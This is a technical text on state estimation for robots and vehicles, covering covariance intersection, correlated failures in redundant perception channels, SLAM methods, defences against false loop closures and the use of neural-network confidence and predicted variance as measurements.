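Often nobody knows the correlation. Two trackers may rely on the same map, or two vehicles may exchange estimates until one receives its own information back as news. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann offered a solution in *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations* (1997). Their method, covariance intersection, combines estimates a and b, with covariances A and B, using a weight ω between 0 and 1:

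P⁻¹ = ω A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) B⁻¹

x = P (ω A⁻¹ a + (1 − ω) B⁻¹ b)

Here x is the combined estimate and P is its stated covariance. If A and B do not understate the errors of a and b, then P does not understate the error of x, however the errors of a and b are correlated. *State Estimation* (2026) adds that this holds for every choice of ω.

The proof is short for a single unknown. Let u and v be the errors of a and b divided by A and B. The error of x is then P (ωu + (1 − ω)v). The square of a weighted average never exceeds the weighted average of the squares:

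(ωu + (1 − ω)v)² ≤ ωu² + (1 − ω)v²

On average u² is at most 1/A and v² at most 1/B, so the right-hand side averages at most 1/P. Multiplying by P² gives an error variance of at most P, whatever the correlation between u and v.

For example, one tracker locates a pedestrian with a variance of 1 m² across the road and 4 m² along it, and another has these values reversed, so their covariance matrices are A = diag(1, 4) and B = diag(4, 1). Covariance intersection with equal weights gives an inverse variance of ½ · 1 + ½ · ¼ = 0.625 in each direction, or a variance of 1.6 m². Naive fusion adds the full inverses, 1 + ¼ = 1.25, which gives 0.8 m². Both methods estimate the same position. The actual variance of that estimate across the road is 0.8 m² if the trackers' errors are independent and 1.44 m² if they are perfectly correlated. Diagonally to the road, it can reach 1.6 m².

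According to *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), ω is usually chosen to minimise either the trace of P, which is the sum of its variances, or the determinant of P. Equal weights minimise both in this example.

Covariance intersection overstates the uncertainty when the sources are independent. In the example, the stated standard deviation is 41% larger than necessary. With a single unknown, the best ω is always 0 or 1, so the method keeps the better estimate and discards the other. Applied to the ten readings with ρ = 0.5, it would give a variance of 1 m², although the variance of their average is 0.55 m². *State Estimation* calls such results pessimistic, because the method treats all data as totally correlated. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) concludes that covariance intersection is nevertheless optimal for its task, so doing better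 requires some knowledge of the correlation.

The guarantee also requires that the error reported for each input is not too small. When the camera misclassified a lorry as a car, the reported error was 0.3 m but the actual error was 19 m. Covariance intersection would carry that underestimate into the fused result.

### Using what is known about the correlation

Split covariance intersection, the subject of *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), suits cases where engineers can separate the independent part of each covariance from the part that may be shared. It inflates only the possibly shared part, dividing it by ω for one source and by 1 − ω for the other, and then fuses the sources as if they were independent. For example, suppose two readings each have a variance of 1 m², half shared and half independent. With equal weights, each variance inflates to 0.5/0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 m²,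 and the fused variance is 0.75 m², which is correct. Naive fusion would give 0.5 m², and ordinary covariance intersection would give 1 m².

Inverse covariance intersection, a later method, applies when two estimates are dependent only because they contain some of the same information. It subtracts a bound on that shared information from the naive sum. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2025) examines this method. For the pedestrian, the method gives a variance of 1.18 m², between the naive 0.8 m² and the cautious 1.6 m².

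A system can also track the correlations themselves. For ten robots that use one another's positions, it must maintain 45 covariance blocks, one for each pair. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) describes a variant that needs less computation, the Schmidt–Kalman filter. It accounts for the uncertainty of secondary quantities and their correlation with the main state, but doesn't try to improve their estimates.

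The standard remedy for a bias is to add it to the state, and this also works for shared errors with an identifiable cause. In the example of the ten readings, the filter would include the shared error as one more unknown, with variance 0.5 m². It would then compute the correct variance of 0.55 m² and weight the radar properly. This requires a model of how large the shared error is and how long it lasts. Engineers can measure both for a gyroscope, but they can hardly do so for a network's errors on an object that was missing from its training data.

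### Alignment and timing

An error in a sensor's mounting angle or clock affects all of its measurements. Suppose a vehicle passes parked cars at 30 m/s and its lidar's time stamps are wrong by 50 ms. Every parked car appears 1.5 m from its true position, and a car approaching at the same speed appears 3 m off. If the vehicle locates itself from 20 landmarks in one sweep, each with an independent error of 0.5 m, its filter calculates a position error of 0.11 m. That figure omits the timing error, which shifts all 20 landmarks by 1.5 m in the same direction.

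A timing error has no effect when nothing moves, so a stationary test in a garage cannot reveal it. The effect of a mounting error grows with distance. A 1° rotation shifts an object's measured position by 17 cm at 10 m and by 1.75 m at 100 m. Comparison with a second sensor can expose either fault, unless both sensors share it, as when they use the same faulty clock.

The filter can estimate both errors if they are included in its state. It models a time offset as shifting each reading by the speed multiplied by the offset, so it can estimate the offset only while something is moving. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* recommends monitoring alignment continuously in this way, and reports that current vehicle networks can keep clocks within a microsecond of each other. Even with synchronised clocks, an image's timestamp will be wrong if the software records when the image arrived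 rather than when it was exposed.

Delays are longer when vehicles and roadside sensors share data by radio. At 15 m/s, a car moves 7.5 m in 500 ms, which is more than its length, so the fused data may show the car twice. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) shows an existing fusion method producing duplicated or shifted bounding boxes in dense traffic at irregular delays of 500 ms. The paper's own method placed more boxes correctly, though it also produced false detections.

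### Two channels and a common cause

Safety engineers have long used redundancy to get reliable systems from less reliable parts. Weast (2020), writing for Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye, argues for this approach in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. He objects to feeding camera, radar and lidar data into a single channel, because that channel relies on all three sensors and may fail if mud covers the camera. He proposes one channel that lets the car drive safely on cameras alone and another that lets it do so on radar and lidar.

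If each channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ · 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Weast is mainly interested in what this means for testing. Nobody can drive 100 million hours to prove that a single channel is that good, but 100 vehicles can cover 10,000 hours in a few months. He counts only failures that could lead to a crash, mainly missed objects. False alarms cause needless braking, which he considers uncomfortable but harmless as long as other drivers keep their distance.

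Everything depends on independence. Suppose one in ten of each channel's failures is a common-cause failure, an event such as heavy rain that disables both. The joint rate is then:

0.1 · 10⁻⁴ + (0.9 · 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is a thousand times the rate Weast gets by multiplication, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. Meeting his stated goal of one failure in 10 million hours requires that fewer than one failure in a thousand have a common cause.

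*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to shared causes of error, including weather that degrades several sensors together and software faults, such as frozen or late frames, which corrupt the data before fusion. Training adds others. If both channels learn from the same recorded drives, they lack examples of the same rare objects, and if annotators overlooked an object, both learn to ignore it.

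Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that two channels with the same small failure probability p, and correlation ρ between their failures, fail together with a probability of about ρp + p². In small experiments with handwritten letters and everyday images, the errors of two networks trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate data lowered this to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using different architectures made almost no difference. Showing the networks different views of an object, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation further, but not enough to justify multiplying failure rates as if the failures were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the numbers from these toy problems do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

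Measurements on real sensors now exist. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their counts allow a direct test of independence:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
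|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| all | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The two detectors miss the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent, and this holds at every distance. The correlation rises from 0.16 within 10 m to 0.51 beyond 50 m. These values are lower than in the toy experiments, so a second type of sensor does help. Still, if a correlation of 0.16 also held for failures that occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ in each detector, both would fail together at a rate of 1.6 · 10⁻⁵.

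That condition may well not hold. Cao and colleagues count misses in single frames, and many of these are of distant or half-hidden objects, which Weast would not regard as failures. Dangerous failures are far rarer and may be more strongly or more weakly correlated than these misses. The analysis also does not separate out the effects of weather or lighting, two of the most likely causes of shared errors.

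No voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) studied how much diversity helps within one type of sensor by comparing seven camera detectors in a driving simulator. Two closely related networks, both from the YOLO family, made the same error on 15.6% of objects, counting false detections as well as misses. The most complementary pair, which had different architectures, did so on 7.1%. If errors were independent and occurred at the same overall rates, they would coincide on about 4% of objects for either pair.

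Testing the channels separately does not show whether they fail together. If the joint failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, engineers who test both at once for Weast's 10,000 hours have only about a 10% chance of seeing a joint failure. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets Weast's goal of one failure in 10 million hours, engineers would need about 30 million hours of testing without a joint failure.

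## Simultaneous localisation and mapping

A robot mapping an unfamiliar place positions each landmark relative to its own estimated position, so every landmark it maps from there shares any error in that estimate. SLAM methods estimate the position and the map together and keep track of the correlations between them. Carlone, Kim and colleagues, in *SLAM Handbook*, credit Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard with coining the name in 1995.

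Without a map, the robot has only odometry, an estimate of its motion from one moment to the next, whose errors accumulate. *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (Cadena, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) reports that good camera-and-IMU odometry drifts by less than 0.5% of the distance travelled, or less than 5 m per kilometre. Even with so little drift, a robot that circles a block on odometry alone records an endless corridor, because nothing connects the end of the lap to its beginning. In a loop closure, the robot makes that connection by recognising a place it visited before and measuring its present position relative to its earlier one.

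### Why the correlations matter

*Estimating Uncertain Spatial Relationships in Robotics* (Smith, Self and Cheeseman, 2013, the online edition of a paper from the 1980s) puts the robot and all mapped objects into one state vector with one covariance matrix. Together these form what the paper calls the stochastic map. In its example, a robot senses object 1, moves, senses object 2, and then senses object 1 again.

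The effect is easy to calculate on a straight line. Suppose the robot starts at a known point and measures every distance with a variance of 1 m². It measures object 1, drives on with a motion error of variance 4 m², and measures object 2. The position of object 2 now has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5 m². Its covariance with the robot's position is 4 m², because the two share the motion error. Measuring object 1 again changes all three variances:

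| | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 4 m² | 1.33 m² |
| Object 1 | 1 m² | 0.83 m² |
| Object 2 | 5 m² | 2.33 m² |

The variance of object 2's position fell by more than half even though the robot did not observe object 2. Most of the error in object 2's estimated position came from error in the robot's own position, and the covariance represented this link, so correcting the robot's estimate also corrected object 2's.

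A filter that stored only the variances would leave the variance of object 2's position at 5 m² and would also count evidence twice. Suppose the robot stays where it is and measures object 2 again. The robot used its own estimated position to place object 2 on the map, so the new measurement contains no information about where the robot is. A filter that also stores the covariances therefore computes a gain of exactly zero for the robot's position. The variance-only filter instead lowers the robot's variance from 1.33 to 1.09 m², and then to 0.77 m² after another measurement.

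*A solution to the simultaneous localization and map building (SLAM) problem* (Dissanayake, Newman and colleagues, 2001) proved that the uncertainty of such a map falls steadily towards a fixed limit. Many researchers had assumed that the map's error would wander and grow without limit, according to *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2025). The uncertainty falls because landmarks do not move, so the prediction step adds noise only to the robot's part of the covariance matrix, and each correction either lowers the landmarks' variances or leaves them unchanged. The limit comes from the robot's uncertainty at the start. An initial error shifts the robot and all the landmarks together without changing the distances between them, so relative measurements cannot remove it.

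### EKF-SLAM

The oldest SLAM algorithm applies the extended Kalman filter to this joint state. Stachniss, Leonard and Thrun (2013), in *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, describe it for a robot on flat ground, where the state has three numbers for the robot's pose (its position and orientation) and two for each landmark. The filter repeats four steps:

1. Predict the robot's new pose from the odometry. The landmarks stay in place, but their covariances with the robot change.
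2. Match each observed feature to the landmark with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, taking into account both the sensor noise and the uncertainty of the map.
3. Correct the whole state, including landmarks that are out of sight.
4. Add unmatched features as new landmarks, with their covariances to everything else. Many programs first keep them on a provisional list until the robot has observed them often enough.

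The covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of landmarks. A hundred landmarks give 203 unknowns and about 41,000 matrix entries, and a thousand landmarks give about 4 million entries. Each correction can change every entry.

A more fundamental problem is that the convergence proof assumes linear models. In 2001 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a counterexample in which a parked robot with an uncertain heading keeps observing the same landmark. The readings give no information about its heading, because rotating the robot and the landmark together about the robot's position leaves every reading unchanged. EKF-SLAM's estimated heading error nevertheless shrinks.

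The cause is that the filter linearises at a different point each time. Suppose the robot's position is exact, its heading θ has a standard deviation of 10°, and the landmark is about 10 m ahead. The sideways part of each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and is approximately:

v = y − d·θ

Here y is the landmark's sideways position and d is the distance at which the filter linearises. If the first distance reading is 10 m and the second is 11 m, with equal variances, the filter uses d = 10 for the first two readings and d = 10.5 for the third. This gives it two different equations in y and θ, so it can solve for both. After three readings the filter reports a standard deviation of 8.1° for the heading, although the readings contain no information about the heading. If d were the same in all three equations, the standard deviation would stay at 10°.

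Sansoni and Tosetti credit Castellanos and colleagues (2004) with showing that, in realistic, non-linear SLAM, this makes the filter's covariance too small, so that it no longer reflects the true error. One remedy, in the example, is to keep the first distance estimate, 10 m, in all later linearisations. Each approximation is then slightly worse, but the filter no longer gains information that does not exist. Stachniss and colleagues mention design rules of this kind, based on an analysis of what the sensors can observe. Another remedy is to divide the map into small local maps, which keeps the heading error, and therefore the linearisation error, small. A third is to keep the old poses in the state and relinearise everything whenever the estimate changes, as factor graphs do.

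The EKF is still in use. Cadena and colleagues name several EKF-based systems that were as accurate as the best of their time, and observe that the EKF's disadvantage shrinks when the linearisation point is accurate, as it usually is when a camera is combined with an IMU.

### FastSLAM

A particle filter is not limited to a single Gaussian, but it would need far too many particles to sample the positions of a hundred landmarks directly. FastSLAM uses the fact that if the robot's path were known, the errors in different landmarks would be independent, because only the path links them. Each particle contains one possible path and a separate small Kalman filter for each landmark, calculated as if that path were true. FastSLAM moves, weights and resamples these particles as in Monte Carlo localisation, except that it weights each one by how well the new reading fits that particle's own map. It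 then corrects the observed landmark in each surviving particle with an EKF update.

Different particles can match the same reading to different landmarks, so the filter can leave an uncertain match open until later readings favour one option. When the robot closes a loop, the filter keeps the particles whose maps fit the place the robot has returned to.

This works only if some particle has followed nearly the right path. In a park data set that Stachniss and colleagues discuss, the position calculated from the vehicle's controls alone was more than 100 m off after 30 minutes. Each resampling also permanently removes some histories. After many nested loops, the remaining particles may share a single version of the distant past, and if that version is wrong, no alternative is left to replace it. The filter then underestimates its uncertainty, as an overconfident EKF does.

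### Factor graphs

Most later systems estimate the entire path at once. They represent the problem as a factor graph, whose nodes are the unknowns (poses, landmarks and sometimes calibration values) and whose factors are the measurements that link them. An odometry reading links two successive poses, and a loop closure links two poses that may be thousands of steps apart. A factor graph whose only unknowns are poses is called a pose graph.

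Under Gaussian noise, the most probable path and map minimise a sum of squares. Cadena and colleagues write the cost as:

X* = argmin Σₖ (hₖ(Xₖ) − zₖ)ᵀ Ωₖ (hₖ(Xₖ) − zₖ)

X stands for all the unknowns and Xₖ for the few that measurement k involves. The function hₖ gives the expected reading, zₖ is the actual reading, and Ωₖ is the inverse of its noise covariance. Stachniss and colleagues compare the graph to masses joined by springs, with stiff springs for precise measurements, which come to rest where the total energy is lowest. The sum is valid only if the errors of different measurements are independent, an assumption the Bayes filter also makes.

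The solver works in rounds:

1. Take an initial guess, usually the path from odometry.
2. Linearise every factor at the current guess, which turns the cost into a quadratic function.
3. Solve the resulting linear equations and move the guess to the solution.
4. Repeat until the solution stops changing.

The matrix H of these equations is the information matrix, and its inverse is the stated covariance of the solution. Each measurement involves only a few unknowns, so H is mostly zeros. Solvers exploit this sparsity, and by 2016 they could handle tens of thousands of variables in a few seconds. The Kalman filter and the graph give the same estimate for linear models with Gaussian noise, but the graph has an advantage for non-linear models because it can linearise old measurements again at a better estimate.

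A SLAM system has a front end, which turns raw data into factors, and a back end, which solves the resulting graph. There is no practical formula for each pixel's brightness as a function of the robot's pose, so the front end picks out distinctive points, tracks them from frame to frame, and proposes loop closures when a place looks like one the robot has already visited. By default, the back end treats every factor as a correct measurement with Gaussian noise.

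### A loop of three measurements

A robot starts at 0 and moves twice along a line. Odometry gives +1.1 m for the first move and +1.0 m for the second. A loop closure then measures the total distance from the start as 2.0 m. All three errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so the variance of each is one unit of 0.01 m². The cost, in these units, is proportional to:

(x₁ − 1.1)² + (x₂ − x₁ − 1.0)² + (x₂ − 2.0)²

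Setting both derivatives to zero gives 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.1 and −x₁ + 2x₂ = 3.0, so x₁ = 1.067 m and x₂ = 2.033 m. The odometry and the closure disagreed by 0.1 m, and the solver divided this equally among the three measurements, changing each by 3.3 cm.

The coefficients of the two equations form the information matrix, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Its inverse has rows (0.667, 0.333) and (0.333, 0.667), so the variance of the last position is 0.667 units. Before the loop closure, this variance was 2 units, one for each move.

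Now suppose the closure is false because the front end wrongly matches the robot's surroundings to the starting point and reports a total of 0 m. Only the right-hand side of the second equation changes, from 3.0 to 1.0, and the solution moves to x₁ = 0.4 m and x₂ = 0.7 m. The information matrix does not change, so the computed variance is still 0.667 units. The solver gives the last position as 0.7 m with a standard deviation of 8 cm, although the robot is about 2 m from the start. The earlier position is also wrong, because the false closure has compressed the whole path.

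Gating would catch the mistake in a loop this short. The closure disagrees with odometry by 2.1 m and the expected variance of that disagreement is 0.03 m², so the normalised innovation squared (NIS) is 2.1² / 0.03 = 147. But loop closures are most valuable after a long drive, when odometry has drifted. After 200 moves, the expected disagreement has a standard deviation of 1.4 m, so the same 2.1 m error has an NIS of only 2.2 and passes the gate.

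### Perceptual aliasing

False closures mostly come from perceptual aliasing, in which two different places, typically office corridors, parking decks or rows of crops, produce similar sensor data. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, stress that such errors come in groups. When a robot drives along a corridor that looks like an earlier one, successive frames match those from the first corridor, producing a series of false closures that agree with one another.

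Older front ends use a method called bag-of-words, which represents an image by counting how often certain small visual patterns appear in it. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025) describes this method as prone to aliasing. It also misses true matches when the light or viewpoint has changed. Learned place recognition uses a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, trained so that images of the same place get similar lists. The front end then proposes as loop closures the earlier images whose lists are most similar to that of the current image. Training makes the network less sensitive to differences such as weather and time of day, but can also make it less sensitive to the small details that distinguish one corridor from the next. A network's confidence in a match does not guarantee that the places are the same.

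*S³* (2026) maps from a single camera with the help of pretrained networks. When it proposed loop closures only between poses that it estimated to be close together, it found a quarter of the true closures and made no false ones. With semantic information added, it found half of them, but 43% of the closures it accepted were false. The test covered only two short recordings of a desk.

*3D Foundation Model-Based Loop Closing for Decentralized Collaborative SLAM* (2026) used MASt3R, a network that reconstructs three-dimensional geometry from a pair of images in a single pass, to find loop closures between the paths of several robots. On one outdoor sequence, this method found 1,122 closures, compared with 29 from lidar and 16 from stereo cameras. To separate good matches from bad, the system divides the network's confidence in a loop match by its confidence in a match between neighbouring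 frames. This ratio worked better than the other criteria tested.

### Defences against false closures

The front end can check the geometry of each proposed closure before passing it on. The usual method, RANSAC, repeatedly picks a few matched points at random, calculates the motion they imply, and counts how many other matches agree with it. *Loop Closure via Maximal Cliques in 3D LiDAR-Based SLAM* (2026) instead searches for the largest set of matches that are all compatible with one another, and confirmed closures for which RANSAC had found no consistent set. Neither method helps if two different places have the same shape.

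Another check compares closures with each other. Suppose one closure links pose 10 to pose 100, and another links pose 12 to pose 102. These form a loop that runs from 10 to 12 by odometry, to 102 by the second closure, back to 100 by odometry and back to 10 by the first closure. The loop should end where it began. If the gap is larger than the uncertainty allows, at least one of the closures is probably false. Pairwise consistency maximisation tests all pairs this way and keeps the largest set in which every pair agrees. *Towards Collaborative Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021) calls it a popular choice for teams of robots. The method's weakness is aliasing. False closures between two similar corridors pass every pairwise test with each other, and if they outnumber the true closures, the method keeps the false set.

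The remaining defences are in the back end. Switchable constraints add one more unknown for each closure, a switch s between 0 and 1, and replace the closure's term in the cost by:

s² · eᵀ Ω e + w · (1 − s)²

Here e is the difference between the expected and measured closure, and w is the penalty for switching the closure off. In the three-measurement example with w = 1, the switch of the false closure falls to 0.002, and the last position returns to the 2.1 m that odometry gave. The switch of the true closure settles at 0.86. A related method, dynamic covariance scaling, has the same effect without extra unknowns because it calculates the best weight from the size of the error.

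Robust costs limit how much a large error can add to the sum. For large errors, the Huber cost grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, but one very bad closure can still distort the map. Truncated least squares stops growing beyond a chosen error c, so a closure with a larger error has no influence. However, the solver computes this error from its current guess, which may be poor. After 200 moves, a guess based on odometry is typically off by 1.4 m, or 14 times the closure's standard deviation. A correct closure then has an error larger than c, so it cannot correct the drift.

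Graduated non-convexity (GNC) is designed to avoid this trap. Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2019), in *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception*, start with an easy cost that has no flat part and change it step by step into the robust one. One version uses the weight:

w = (μc² / (r² + μc²))²

In this formula r is the size of the closure's error and μ controls how tolerant the cost is. The method proceeds as follows:

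1. Give every closure a weight of 1 and solve the graph.
2. Choose μ so that μc² is twice the largest squared error.
3. Calculate the weights, solve the weighted graph, and divide μ by 1.4.
4. Repeat the third step until μ falls below 1.

With odometry fully trusted, the method lowers the false closure's weight from 1 to 0.44, 0.13 and 0.02, and the last position moves from 0.7 m to 1.1, 1.7 and 2.0 m. Because the closure loses its influence gradually, all the other closures can correct the path before the cost function becomes strict. Yang and colleagues do not guarantee that the method finds the best solution.

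### How many false closures a back end can withstand

In Yang and colleagues' tests on two recordings from indoor robots, the truncated version of GNC gave acceptable paths with up to 70–80% false closures on one recording and up to 90% on the other. *Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (2022) found this version robust to up to 90% false closures on the first recording too, but the version with the formula above failed once 60–70% of closures were false.

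The most complete recent comparison is by Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer (2026), in *TACO*. They count a run as successful if the average position error of the path stays below 0.75 m. Their own method, TACO, accepts a closure only if it fits the earlier ones, and re-examines its last ten acceptances with switchable constraints. Max-mixture lets the solver choose between a narrow and a broad error distribution for each closure, and RRR tests closures in groups that are close together in time. The table gives the percentage of successful runs by share of false closures:

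| Method | 2D, 10% | 2D, 50% | 2D, 90% | 3D, 10% | 3D, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable constraints | 100 | 95 | 87 | 100 | 97 |
| Dynamic covariance scaling | 100 | 93 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| GNC | 100 | 93 | 63 | 100 | 43 |
| TACO | 100 | 90 | 53 | 97 | 83 |
| Max-mixture | 70 | 3 | – | 53 | 27 |
| RRR | 40 | 0 | – | 90 | 63 |

The Huber cost failed in every 2D run. With 50% false closures in 2D, GNC took an average of 23 seconds to process each new closure, compared with 0.05 seconds for TACO. With switchable constraints, the success rate fell by five percentage points when the share of accepted closures that were correct fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%. Olivastri and colleagues conclude that accepting a false closure is worse than rejecting a true one, which only leaves some drift uncorrected. By that standard, the extra closures that *S³* gained from semantic information helped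 only if its back end could remove the false ones.

These rates apply to false closures between randomly chosen poses. Random errors are usually inconsistent with one another, which makes them much easier to detect than errors from aliasing. Lajoie and colleagues tested groups of consistent false closures. In simulation, the error of switchable constraints grew quickly once more than 30% of closures were false. On a real recording with about 128 true closures, 20 grouped false ones gave the method an average error of 1.46 m, no better than the 1.45 m of odometry alone. Dynamic covariance scaling did equally badly at its recommended setting, but reached 0.05 m at another. RRR, which has the lowest 2D success rates in the table above, had an error of only 0.05–0.06 m. The two studies tuned the methods differently, but such a complete reversal suggests that success rates against random errors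 poorly predict performance in a building with repeated corridors.

Lajoie and colleagues' method links decisions about neighbouring loop closures, so that rejecting one makes it easier to reject the next. It needs no initial guess. In simulation it rejected all false closures even when half of all closures were false, and on a real recording its error was 0.04 m. But it was slow, and numerical difficulties limited it to small two-dimensional maps.

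Bad odometry is another common cause of failure. *An Adaptive Graduated Nonconvexity Loss Function for Robust Nonlinear Least Squares Solutions* (2023) found that ordinary robust costs rejected true loop closures when the initial path was very noisy. GNC could handle the noise alone, but it failed when there were also many false closures, because these dominated its first iterations, when all weights were still high. GNC can also be inaccurate with learned closures. With the 1,122 closures from MASt3R, its average error was 19.3 m, compared with 5.4 m for another solver using the same closures. On a different sequence, the errors were 46.0 m and 2.4 m.

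Long stretches without a loop closure are dangerous because the solver can spread a false closure's error over many odometry steps. Suppose a loop has 99 odometry steps and one closure, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the back end accepts the closure if no measurement has an error above 1.96 standard deviations. It would accept a disagreement of up to 19.6 m, because each measurement has to absorb only 0.196 m. A gate on the innovation of the whole loop would reject any disagreement above 1.96 m. TACO gives odometry ten times its normal weight during the test. The closure then absorbs ten times as much of the disagreement as any single odometry step, which lowers the limit in this example to 2.1 m.

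Once a false loop closure is in the graph, it distorts the estimate that the back end uses to check later ones. *S³* tested this with a fabricated closure that was wrong by 0.5 m and 15°. Later true closures did not repair the damage, because the system applied them to a map that was already wrong. The experiment also gave no evidence that the system's acceptance test helped, since the path error was 7% lower when the false closure bypassed the test. A graph makes repair possible because it keeps each measurement as a separate factor that the back end can delete, whereas a filter merges each measurement into its state estimate and cannot remove it later.

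### The argument over neglected uncertainty

Sansoni and Tosetti argue that the field has largely stopped checking whether its stated uncertainties are correct. They date the change to around 2012, when two public datasets, TUM RGB-D and KITTI, made error in the estimated path the standard measure of success. A year earlier, the widely used solver g2o had made graph optimisation easy. It requires an information matrix for every measurement but does not check where the values come from, so users can enter whatever weights give the best path. Sansoni and Tosetti say that uncertainty ellipses then disappeared from published results and consistency tests became rare. They call the outcome a confidence trap, in which systems are accurate on benchmarks but cannot detect when their estimates are wrong.

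Incremental smoothing and mapping (iSAM), which Michael Kaess presented in his 2008 doctoral thesis, showed that graph-based SLAM can provide covariances while the robot is moving. It stores a triangular matrix R with RᵀR = H and, when a measurement arrives, updates only the part of R that the measurement affects. For the three-measurement example, R has the rows (√2, −1/√2) and (0, √1.5). The solver can find the variance of the last position without inverting H, by dividing one by the square of R's last entry, which gives 1/1.5 ≈ 0.667. Other variances take more steps, but the solver can calculate only the ones it needs, for example to decide whether a proposed loop closure is plausible.

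This answers the objection that covariances take too much computation, but not the charge itself. iSAM's covariances are exact only for the linearised model and the noise levels the engineer entered. The false closure leaves R unchanged, so iSAM would return the same 0.667 units for a position that is wrong by more than a metre. A consistent result requires correct noise levels, independent errors and no false closures. The noise levels can instead come from a network that predicts the covariance of each measurement, but someone still has to check them.

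Sansoni and Tosetti infer a decline from how often publications mention uncertainty compared with optimisation, but that count does not measure how overconfident the systems are. Their opening example, aircraft misled by false satellite signals, is not a failure of SLAM either. Olivastri and colleagues give firmer support for part of the argument by showing that path error can be misleading even as a measure of accuracy. If a false loop closure collapses the path to a point, the reported error cannot exceed the size of the true path, whereas a path that diverges can have an error of any size. In their 2D tests, the average path error therefore ranked RRR above max-mixture, although max-mixture succeeded more often.

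A consistency test would not be hard to add to such benchmarks. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) requires an accurate reference path, which the recordings include, and covariances, which a solver like iSAM can supply. Each recording is a single run, so a meaningful average would need many recordings, including some with repeated corridors. That average would describe only typical errors, and guaranteed bounds on rare, large errors require different methods.

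## Using a neural network's output as a measurement

Filters and factor graphs need a measurement's value and the covariance of its error, in physical units such as m². The errors must also average roughly zero. A lidar manufacturer can measure the error's average and covariance on a test bench and print them in the data sheet. A neural network's error, however, depends on the scene, and a network trained only to make accurate estimates outputs no covariance. Most detectors give each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is not an error in physical units, although engineers may be tempted to convert it into a variance.

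### What a confidence score means

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a score as calibrated if it matches the observed success rate, so predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. Which predictions count as correct depends on convention. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, which accepts a box if its centre lies within 2 m of the real object's centre. Boxes that are 0.1 m and 1.9 m off both count as correct, so even a perfectly calibrated score does not give the size of the position error. It does not give the error's direction either, although a camera's error is much larger along the line of sight than across it. For a detector that works in the image, the 2.5 m wide lorry in the earlier example counts as correct because the box fits the vehicle. This justifies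 a high score, even though the distance computed from the box is 19 m too short.

Beemelmanns and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which compares the score with a location quality that falls from 1 for a perfect box to 0 for a box 2 m off. A false detection also gets 0. A calibrated score of 0.75 could then mean that every box is 0.5 m off, or that three in four are perfect and the fourth is a false detection. A filter needs a suitable covariance in the first case and a way to reject one measurement in four in the second. One number cannot provide both, so their detector outputs separate uncertainties for the position, size and heading of each box alongside its score.

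### Training a network to predict its own error

To learn a variance, a network gets a second output, σ², next to its estimate x̂. Nobody can label the correct variance of a single image. Instead, the training program compares the estimate with the true value x and minimises the Gaussian likelihood loss:

L = (x̂ − x)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

This is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density, without its constant term. The first term penalises a small σ when the error is large, and the second penalises a large σ whatever the error. For an error of 3 m, the loss is 4.5 at σ = 1 m, 1.6 at σ = 3 m and 2.3 at σ = 10 m. Over many similar inputs, the loss is lowest when σ² equals their mean squared error.

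The network can therefore learn how noise depends on the scene. In the car-following example, a two-pixel error in the box's width changes the estimated distance by 0.7 m for a car at 25 m, 2.8 m at 50 m and 11 m at 100 m. A network trained on enough cars at each distance will output roughly these values without being given the formula. For several quantities at once, the loss becomes ½ (eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e + log det Σ), where e is the vector of errors and Σ is their predicted covariance matrix. To ensure that Σ is valid, the network usually outputs a triangular matrix L, and the software computes Σ = L Lᵀ.

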